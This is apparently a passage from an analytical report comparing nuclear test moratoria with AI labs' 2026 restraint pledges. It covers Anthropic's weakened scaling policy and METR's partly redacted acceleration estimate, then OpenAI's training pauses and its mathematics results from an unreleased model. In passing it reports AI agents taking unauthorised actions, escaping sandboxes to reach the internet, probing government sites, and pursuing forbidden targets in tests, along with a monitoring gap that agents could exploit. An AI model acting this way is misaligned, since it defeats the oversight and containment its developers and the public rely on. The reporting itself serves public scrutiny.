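China and Russia describe the accusation as an excuse for American tests. The timing gives them some support, because Trump ordered tests before his officials published their evidence. The idea of an American test also predated the evidence. reporter.gr's *Το... παρελθόν ΗΠΑ, Κίνας, Ρωσίας στις πυρηνικές δοκιμές* reports that officials in Trump's first administration discussed one in 2020, on the grounds that Russia and China had already broken the zero-yield standard. According to SWP, they saw it as a way to force China into arms control talks, but then dismissed it as impractical.

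Protecting secret sources does not explain the delay very well. The recording Yeaw described came from a CTBTO station whose data go to all the signatories, so the United States could have discussed it in 2020 without revealing any secrets. On the other hand, a government looking for a reason to test would presumably have gone on to test. SWP cites a presidential directive from the 1990s that estimates the NNSA could carry out a simple test within six to ten months, but it had not done so more than a year after Trump's order.

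The two readings can both be partly right. Washington may sincerely believe that China tested, yet have waited to say so until the charge was useful, much as it named the 9M729 publicly years after detecting it. Osugi considers the link between the accusation and any American plan to test unclear. Motive matters for judging the officials, but it does not change what the seismic record can show. A mistaken accusation could weaken the moratorium even if the officials believed it.

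### Charges against Russia and the moratorium at the end of 2026

The United States has made a similar but less detailed charge against Russia. In 2019 Robert Ashley, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said Russia was "probably" not observing its moratorium in a way consistent with the zero-yield standard. DiNanno went further in Geneva, saying American compliance reports had found that Russia had conducted supercritical tests. He gave no date or location for any of them, so independent seismologists have no specific event to check.

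Russia calls the charges groundless. In September 2026 its foreign ministry said that Russia was still observing the Soviet moratorium of 1990. The statement, reported in Интерфакс's *МИД отметил, что РФ продолжает соблюдать свой добровольный мораторий на ядерные испытания*, repeated President Putin's November 2025 warning that Russia would have to respond if the United States or another signatory carried out a full nuclear test. His government had also given instructions to prepare the Novaya Zemlya site in case it was needed.

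No state is known to have resumed explosive testing by late 2026. In mid-November, Коммерсантъ's *Глава ПК ОДВЗЯИ предупредил об «эффекте домино» в случае новых ядерных испытаний* noted that none of the recognised nuclear powers had carried out such a test since the mid-1990s, and that the most recent test was North Korea's in 2017. Floyd warned in the same article that if one major power resumed testing, others would very probably follow. Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy in Vienna, urged all the nuclear states to keep their moratoria. But he thought it "too optimistic" to rule out new tests, according to Comănescu (2026) in *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global*.

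## Anthropic's calls for slower progress and its unreleased models, 2023 to 2026

No treaty limits the training of AI models, so AI developers' pledges of restraint resemble the voluntary test moratoria more than the CTBT. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, first set a rule for its own conduct and later asked the whole industry to slow down together. In November 2026 outside evaluators reported that its models were improving about twice as fast as before. Some of their evidence came from unreleased models, and Anthropic kept most of the best evidence from the public. Whether Anthropic was using a promise of restraint to hide a capability depends first on what it had promised.

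### From a rule to a request

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the policy's central idea is that the company tests its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and does not release a model that is too risky until it has adequate safeguards. Anthropic also committed to pausing development if its safety measures fell behind. No law enforced the policy, but it was a real pledge of restraint because it specified what Anthropic would stop doing and did not depend on rivals promising the same.

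Anthropic weakened the policy in stages. In the 2023 version, it promised to define a fourth level of safeguards, ASL-4, by the time its models reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections but without the detailed warning signs for ASL-4 that it had promised. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 text was outdated. The main list of changes on Anthropic's website did not mention the promise's removal, but a marked-up copy linked from the same page showed it.

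Version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause in February 2026, as Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* (2026) reported. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so Anthropic could almost always say it lacked such a lead.

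From then on, Anthropic mostly talked about restraint as something for the industry to do together. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, says that the company's first pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did the same. In July, employees wrote a letter on the subject titled "Pacing the Frontier", which did not commit the company. At the end of August, Anthropic said that the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

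On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he argued developers should increase their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) lists his three steps as embedded evaluators, coordination within the industry and global cooperation. Anthropic committed unilaterally to only the first step, which OpenAI promised to match.

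Anthropic had therefore promised to give outsiders access, but had not promised to slow down on its own. The 1958 moratorium was also conditional, but the three governments stopped testing while each waited to see what the others would do.

Anthropic paused some work over the summer, after two incidents came to light in late July. In one of them, its model Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. Axios described a narrower pause, which affected some training environments and gave the company time to improve its monitoring and isolate its models better. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. The company described these measures only afterwards, so outsiders could not verify at the time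 that it was keeping a promise.

### METR's assessment

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) is a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models and studies their risks. Anthropic invited it to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and that METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. The team interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal test scores, staff surveys, and records of computing power and headcount. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive.

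METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task is one that a program or another model can grade, such as a coding problem with automatic checks. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This range is the team's judgement, not a statistical interval.

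The main calculation behind it uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. On this measure, Anthropic had made about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

The estimate depends on the method. According to Bot Mutiny, other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the lower figure may arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the first explanation is right, some of the apparent acceleration comes from a starting point that was too low. All these figures are above 1, so the evidence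 for some acceleration is stronger than the evidence for a doubling.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, had not caused Anthropic's speedup. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though it thought that other causes had played a large part in late 2025. If the index figure of 1.9 is right, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI's contribution Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

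Employees told METR that AI mostly assisted researchers and seldom did research alone, although there were signs that this would soon change. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, staff who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was twice what employees had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because respondents had put little effort into their answers and a company speeds up less than its individual employees do. For example, a researcher who writes code faster may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

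Most of the METR team members who worked on the project accepted the estimate of about two, but considerable disagreement remained. METR considered a marked acceleration surprising in principle, because research usually gets harder as it advances and progress had depended on ever more compute.

METR also listed reasons it might be wrong in either direction. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, so the real acceleration could be smaller. It could also be larger, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and the index had sometimes lagged behind models' real-world effects. METR saw no obstacle likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, because its view of several obstacles had changed as it received more detail.

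### Adding the unreleased models

METR studied several models that the public could not use. The Indian Express lists three recent ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. METR also had data on an unreleased model from 2022.

Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the technical document that accompanies a model's release. Infobae reports that METR's figure of 1.9 was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The difference is well within the margin of error.

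The new models matter more for judging the trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the released models alone could fit a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change in the rate of progress, but he argues that the internal models rule this out.

A hypothetical example shows why later models help distinguish a one-time jump from a lasting increase in the growth rate. Suppose an index used to rise by 10 points a year. If it jumps by 5 points and then resumes its old rate, it will have gained 15 points after a year. If its growth rate rises to 19 points a year instead, it will have gained 19. The two paths meet after about seven months, so a model from around then fits both equally well. Distinguishing them requires later models, and in this case Anthropic had not released the latest ones.

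A rival or government that knew only the released models would therefore have underestimated Anthropic's best models and might have missed the faster trend. But a model can be unreleased without being secret. Companies hold models back to finish work on them or to test their safety, and Tech Trenches says Anthropic was holding some newer ones until it had better filters against misuse. When it disclosed its summer pause, Anthropic had also acknowledged that it was training unreleased models.

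Anthropic finished Model 3 within weeks of the partial pause, and Model 4 around the time of Amodei's September essay or shortly after. Finishing them broke no promise, but the pause and the essay evidently did not delay new models for long.

### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic gave METR access on the condition that it could redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR could still state its broadest conclusions freely, and could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR reported that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". According to thezvi, METR had submitted about 100 pages, and the redactions covered its analysis of possible obstacles to further progress.

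Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is plausible, because a detailed account of how to do research faster would undermine a campaign for slower progress. But Anthropic could give the same reason for removing information that was merely valuable or embarrassing, and outsiders cannot tell the difference. The United States had also withheld its best evidence about Russia's 9M729 missile, but it did so to protect its means of watching another country, while Anthropic was deciding what the public could read about itself. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

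Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 shows the gap between its public and private statements most directly, because the company wrote two versions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares them using METR's account. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The central estimate in the private version was also just below two, and Anthropic thought it was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

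The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate but left out a doubt readers would have wanted to know about. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as finding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The wording recalls Russia's habit of declaring just under 13,000 troops for exercises that outside estimates often put at several times that size. However, Anthropic's public figure was almost the same as its private one.

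The exact number mattered because Anthropic's policy includes warning thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. By November, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought that Anthropic had crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration", based on her own reading of the report and the policy.

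Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, replied the day METR published. In the statement ETV Bharat reproduces, he said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say by how much. "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". The explanation METR quoted does not include the commercial reason. McCandlish also said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its scaling policy.

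### The announcements of 30 November

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The offering raised $81 billion, the most on record, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Eleven days later, Amodei published the second part of his essay and announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first major stage of training, in which a model learns general patterns from a large amount of data.

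Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment with human values and to protect its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) from theft. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, and it had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. The delay could last longer if the safety work had not progressed enough by January.

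Amodei also announced that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research intended to make later models more capable. Research on safety, alignment and security is exempt, and he called the rule an experiment. According to Tech Trenches, he also wanted Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days, because AI might soon be able to build its own successor.

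Unlike the September call, these were restraint pledges, because Anthropic named particular things it would not do and did not wait for its rivals to agree. But they did not stop the company's other research, and an older model could still help with capability work during the 14 days. Amodei still called a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

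The same day, Anthropic presented a new result from its unreleased models. Gulf News' *Anthropic is slowing AI development* describes four papers on post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Much of this encryption relies on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, because some problems about them seem too hard for any computer to solve. Designers often give the lattices extra structure to make the encryption more efficient, but that structure may also give attackers something to exploit. Anthropic said the findings did not threaten any system now in use but reduced its long-term confidence in structured lattices.

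Anthropic announced this demonstration, and no pledge forbade it. Rivals and governments could see from it that Anthropic's unreleased models could contribute to research on a problem that matters to national security. They could not see how much the models had done alone, because outside cryptographers and the US government had also helped. Publishing the demonstration with the delay made the delay look like the choice of a company that was ahead, whether or not Anthropic intended that.

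### Concealment, candour and the share listing

The August reports and the redactions give some support to the least favourable interpretation, that Anthropic asked everyone to slow down while hiding how fast it was going. But outsiders already had some evidence of the speed-up. Anthropic had said that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024, and METR (2026) concluded from this figure in a July note that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output.

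One of METR's models calculates research output by multiplying coding output by the output of all other work, each raised to the power of its share of working time. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and coding output rises eightfold, research output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. This figure measures research output rather than the speed at which models improve, and it assumes that the new code is as useful as the old. The note did not settle the matter even for METR. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and was among the many people surprised by the November finding.

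Anthropic's own published estimates also rose. thezvi notes that Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report. According to Brinsa, Amodei's first concern in the September essay was AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI. Anthropic therefore disclosed that it was accelerating, and roughly by how much, but withheld the causes and the best evidence. It had not promised to slow down on its own, so the case differs from the secret experiments at Los Alamos, where officials hid the activity itself from the public during a moratorium.

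Anthropic may also have invited METR because an independent finding of rapid progress would strengthen its argument for rules. McCandlish said that reviewers with more access are better placed to highlight such situations. In May, METR (2026) had publicly found that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR objected to the small staff survey and said that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it. Anthropic then gave METR more data. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of the risk reports, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* (as thezvi) that the August report revealed a good deal that the company did not have to disclose, some of it alarming.

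The share listing gives a commercial reason for the same conduct. METR's report came out two weeks before trading began, and investors may like to hear that a company's products are improving twice as fast. An outside evaluator's finding is harder to fake than a company's own claim. A reputation for safety is also valuable. An analysis from Fudan University describes Anthropic's initiative as part of a long effort to build a safety narrative that reinforces its market position.

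The timing does not prove a commercial motive. McCandlish said the work with METR had begun earlier in the year, in anticipation of faster progress, and a company mainly trying to impress investors might have published more of the evidence. But companies plan share offerings months ahead, so the earlier start does not rule one out. Anthropic may sincerely want rules that would also suit its business. The evidence fits that explanation better than deliberate concealment, although the August wording still counts against the company.

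### The cost of the delay and who can check it

Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models trail American ones by six to 12 months. Six weeks would be about half the lead over an American rival three months behind. It is less substantial compared with Anthropic's recent pace, because a year at 1.9 times the old rate would still produce about 1.7 times the old annual progress even if the company made no progress during those six weeks.

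Anthropic kept selling new products despite the delay. Tech Trenches points out that the company released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay and two more models ten days before the listing. By comparison, it had held Mythos back from February to June, which Amodei later said had probably given up much of a lead of several months. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the day of the November essay, but MSCI was adding the company to its indexes at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy. The rise is therefore weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

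The best public evidence that Anthropic postponed something is its share prospectus. The company filed it on 26 October, more than a month before the essay, and said it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new base model by over a month. It listed losing ground to competitors among the risks for investors. The prospectus's account of the delay is more credible than a promise in an essay because Anthropic could face legal consequences for a false statement in a prospectus. The filing also shows that the company had decided on a delay before METR published its findings.

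Outsiders still cannot check the length of the delay. Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see pretraining begin. METR saw forecasts for a future model, but its work ended on 29 October and its report covered speed rather than the schedule. An embedded evaluator with access to training records could confirm the start date fairly easily. The 14-day rule would be harder to check, because the evaluator would have to judge the purpose of each piece of research. Cleaner training data, for example, can make a model both safer and more capable, and Anthropic decides which of those purposes counts.

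## OpenAI's training pauses and the results it published from an unreleased model

While Anthropic was calling for slower progress, its rival OpenAI twice paused some of its own training. Between the two pauses, one of OpenAI's unreleased models produced a solution to a famous open problem in mathematics. Five days after the second pause ended, the company published hundreds more results. Outsiders could check many of the proofs, but they could verify very little about the model or how closely OpenAI had kept to its pauses.

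### The summer restrictions

Both pauses followed incidents in which AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks) got out of the closed environments where OpenAI was testing or training them. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down the service in which models ran code during training, then restored it with tighter limits. On 18 August, it disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its "latest models intended for deployment". In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives. OpenAI did not give exact dates for this second pause, and the public learned of it only after it ended.

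OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of a model called Astra, on hold for longer. It restarted the run on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026), but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

Astra was also under a separate restriction. On 7 August OpenAI announced that the model might have "critical" cyber capabilities, roughly the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's Preparedness Framework, safety rules first published in 2023, required it to slow Astra's development until it had adequate safeguards. Of the year's measures, this one most resembles a company keeping an earlier pledge, because OpenAI adopted the framework before it had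 a model at that level.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that other research and work on customer products continued during the two-week pause. As OpenAI described it, the pause did not cover pretraining, older models or models it did not intend to release.

*Research acceleration* (2026) gives unusually frank figures on OpenAI's use of computing power. In the week after 7 August, Astra-class models used 59.2 per cent less computing power for reinforcement learning, while other models used 17.2 per cent more, offsetting about 85 per cent of the decrease. These numbers imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the computing power in the work OpenAI analysed, and that the total fell by only about 2 per cent. Researchers had mostly moved to other models. The restriction may still have slowed OpenAI's most advanced work, but it hardly reduced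 the amount of training.

### The September pause and its late announcement

On 25 September OpenAI announced a second pause. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites*. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that the pause covered training, evaluation and any use of tools by the company's most capable models. Less capable models could carry on, as could the most capable ones when working without tools.

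OpenAI also kept testing its defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* says the company had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and reached the internet. After making repairs, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and "internal inference" (its own use of the models) on 1 October. The phrase suggests customers could use released models throughout the pause. OpenAI counts the 11 days from 20 September, so nearly half the pause had passed before the public heard of it.

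The public heard even later that the pause had ended. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI disclosed the resumption on 23 October, so for three weeks anyone relying on its September statement would have believed that training was still paused. Unlike Eisenhower, who promised in 1959 to announce his intention before testing again, OpenAI had not promised any notice, and it alone decided when it was confident enough to resume. The day before the disclosure, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported flaws in OpenAI's internal systems that they had found earlier in the year. Agents could have used one flaw to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had repaired the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two evaluators had not verified this.

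During the pause OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Associated Press (2026) that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. The decision concerned only public release and did not prevent OpenAI from using the model internally once the pause was over. It also did not apply to GPT-6 Astra, which the company had released on 3 September and described as the product of its largest training run yet.

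### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. Mathematicians had not known whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

On 8 September OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had proved that such a breakdown can happen. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, nearly 100 agents first worked for about 50 hours on the related Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's internal friction. About 10,000 agents then worked on the main problem for 88 hours and constructed a vortex that tightens and spins ever faster while its total energy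 stays finite. Another AI model took 17 hours to translate the argument into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, criticised the company for announcing the result on a call with reporters. OpenAI then published the 166-page manuscript and the Lean code. The code compiled, and by late September mathematicians generally believed the proof was correct, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). A successful check shows that the conclusion follows from the formal statement of the problem, but people still have to confirm that this statement matches the original question. The Clay institute had not accepted the proof when OpenAI announced it. Mathematicians also found the manuscript nearly unreadable, and James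 Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it.

NPR estimated that the proof cost $6 million to $10 million by applying the prices of OpenAI's best public model to the 130 billion tokens (pieces of text) that the agents had generated. The figure was $15 million to $20 million including the other problems that OpenAI tried in the same effort. These estimates are uncertain because a public price includes a profit margin or a subsidy, and the unreleased model may cost more or less to run than the public one.

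Outsiders also cannot tell how much the system relied on other people's ideas. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not where its ideas came from. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been getting close to a related result using several AI tools, including OpenAI's chatbot. Buckmaster told NPR that OpenAI knew more about their approach than it admitted. OpenAI denies using their prompts or proofs. The dispute affects what the result shows about the model, because finding an approach is much harder than completing someone else's.

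### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. Another manuscript contains a claimed proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers. Most results came from one fixed procedure, but The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the Riemann manuscript did not, and that a person edited its text.

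Errors came to light within a day. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, because one had a wrong sign and the other two depended on it, and revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version by late November. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the work to be correct or correctable but thought some proofs without a Lean version would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

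OpenAI's earlier claims gave reason for caution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that in October 2025 OpenAI staff credited a model with solving ten open problems, when it had only found existing solutions in the literature. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes how OpenAI ran an internal model on ten unpublished research problems in February 2026. OpenAI first claimed to have solved six and then, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*, reduced the claim to five. The results checked in Lean are much more reliable than either of these claims.

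OpenAI disclosed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems, but not which ones the model failed to solve. Sutherland thinks it should publish those too. The failures matter for judging both the model's ability and how much computing power it needs. OpenAI said that an average result took as much computing power as three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service. If every attempt took that much, the whole evaluation would have used the equivalent of about 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each group of published results. The true figure could be higher or lower, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how long the model spent on the problems it failed to solve.

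The company also withheld the model's name and the prompts. Some of the questions were so specialised that several mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them, and suspected that the model had posed them. If so, it may have favoured questions it could answer, and the number of solutions would be a poor guide to its performance on problems that people choose.

### Whether the model ran during a pause

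The Navier–Stokes effort ran from 1 to 6 September, after OpenAI had restarted its largest run and two weeks before the next pause, so it broke neither pause.

The dates for the 722 manuscripts are missing. OpenAI had said in September that the model had already resolved more than 100 open problems, so at least some of the work was done before October. The rest, or the translation of proofs into Lean, could have happened between 20 September and 1 October. Checking a proof in Lean requires using a tool, which the pause forbade for the most capable models. Public evidence neither shows nor rules out that OpenAI did this in that period.

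The model's training is equally hard to date. By 1 September OpenAI had noticed what it called a step change in the model's performance, so some of the training may have happened that summer. But the two-week pause covered only models intended for deployment, so it applied to this one only if OpenAI already intended in July to release it. OpenAI now says it is working to release the model but gives no date.

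The same question applies to an earlier publication, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which OpenAI released on 1 August, while the summer restrictions were in force. The paper includes results from an internal version of Astra, but OpenAI did not say when Astra produced them. Most of the computing power that Astra-class models used for reinforcement learning experiments between 20 July and 6 August went on testing safeguards, so Astra may well have produced the results earlier.

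### Withheld and anonymous models

Long before 2026, OpenAI had announced models that the public could not use. In February 2019 it described GPT-2, a program that generated text, but released only a small version because it feared misuse. It published larger versions in stages and the full model that November. People could compare the versions and eventually test the original claims, which they cannot yet do with the mathematics model.

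Developers have also let people use a model without saying whose it was. In the spring of 2024, shortly before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI entered it on a public leaderboard as "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot". Users of the leaderboard vote on pairs of answers without knowing which models wrote them. An alias lets a developer collect ratings before a launch, and it also attracts speculation. For a few weeks, users could see what the model could do but could not attribute it to OpenAI. OpenAI had not promised to refrain from undisclosed demonstrations like this.

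In 2026 developers more often disclosed a model's abilities and restricted access to it. Anthropic held back Mythos for several months, and OpenAI initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber functions. OpenAI sometimes restricted its own staff's access for safety reasons too. In May it announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among a set of points. About two months later it said it had paused access to that model during limited internal use because of unwanted behaviour.

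### Capability revealed by accident

When agents break out of a test environment, an outside victim may notice before the developer does. A breakout is good evidence of capability, since a weaker model could not have found the same flaws. But it is not a deliberate demonstration, because nobody at the company chose the target or the timing. It resembles the American nuclear safety test of 1957 that unexpectedly yielded 500 tons, and it reveals a failure of control that a developer would rather not publicize.

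Accidents are also a poor way to compare models' capabilities, because they depend on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that it had placed forbidden targets within reach of two models during very hard hacking tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, tried to get at them in 56 per cent of the tests. Astra never did, although it was much better at finding and exploiting flaws. Ranking the models' capabilities by how often they misbehaved would therefore have put Sol above Astra. The tests were simulated and run without the usual cyber safeguards, so they do not show how often either model would misbehave in ordinary use.

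### Why publish, and why pause

OpenAI says it published the mathematics to help the field advance. The poor writing is evidence against this, though the company has promised workshops and better explanations. OpenAI also had a technical reason to run the evaluation, since its models had reached the top of its existing mathematics benchmarks.

Rivalry clearly played a part in the Navier–Stokes effort. OpenAI said it started the work after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the prize problems. Buckmaster says the company offered to put him on its paper if he dropped Alpöge, his collaborator at Anthropic. Because the proof is hard to fake, Anthropic could learn from it that OpenAI's best model was stronger than the one on sale, but not whether OpenAI would slow down.

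Investors were another possible audience. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) suggests that results in research-level mathematics support the idea that OpenAI is close to artificial general intelligence, which could help its planned share listing at a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era" at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). This motive is plausible, but the only evidence for it is the timing.

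Impressive results can also attract talented staff, but the release alienated some people OpenAI might want to recruit. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reported that the Association for Human Mathematics called the release "a demonstration of power" and asked mathematicians to stop working with the company. Others were enthusiastic, including Michael Douglas of Harvard, who spoke of a new era.

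OpenAI may also have wanted to warn people. It argued in *Research acceleration* that the public needs to know how AI is developing inside the laboratories. But if the manuscripts were mainly a warning, the company would probably have said more about the model that wrote them.

Sceptics have also questioned OpenAI's motives for the pauses. Tangermann (2026), in *Is There a Secret Reason for the Industry-Wide AI Slowdown?*, quotes the journalist Steven Vaughan-Nichols, who thinks a slowdown could save OpenAI money on research and stop weaker American rivals from catching up. The figures for August fit badly with saving money, since OpenAI kept using nearly all of the computing power and estimated that its new monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covered. Holding back rivals makes sense as a motive only if every company slows down, because a company that pauses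 alone gives its rivals time to catch up.

### What OpenAI left undisclosed

None of this was a concealed or disavowed demonstration like those at Los Alamos or in Russia's missile programme. OpenAI announced the mathematics, claimed it as its own model's work and published much of the evidence. It also volunteered the figures showing that its researchers had moved to other models in August. It withheld the model's identity, the list of failures and the dates of the runs. The weeks of silence after 1 October come closest to the earlier cases, because OpenAI let a public statement of restraint stand after it had stopped being true. But it had promised to pause only until it was satisfied with its safeguards, and it disclosed the 1 October date itself.

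### The promise of employee-like access

An outsider working inside the company could have settled some of these questions. When Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators on 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match him and spoke of "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, whose tasks ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes:

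- Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would notice.
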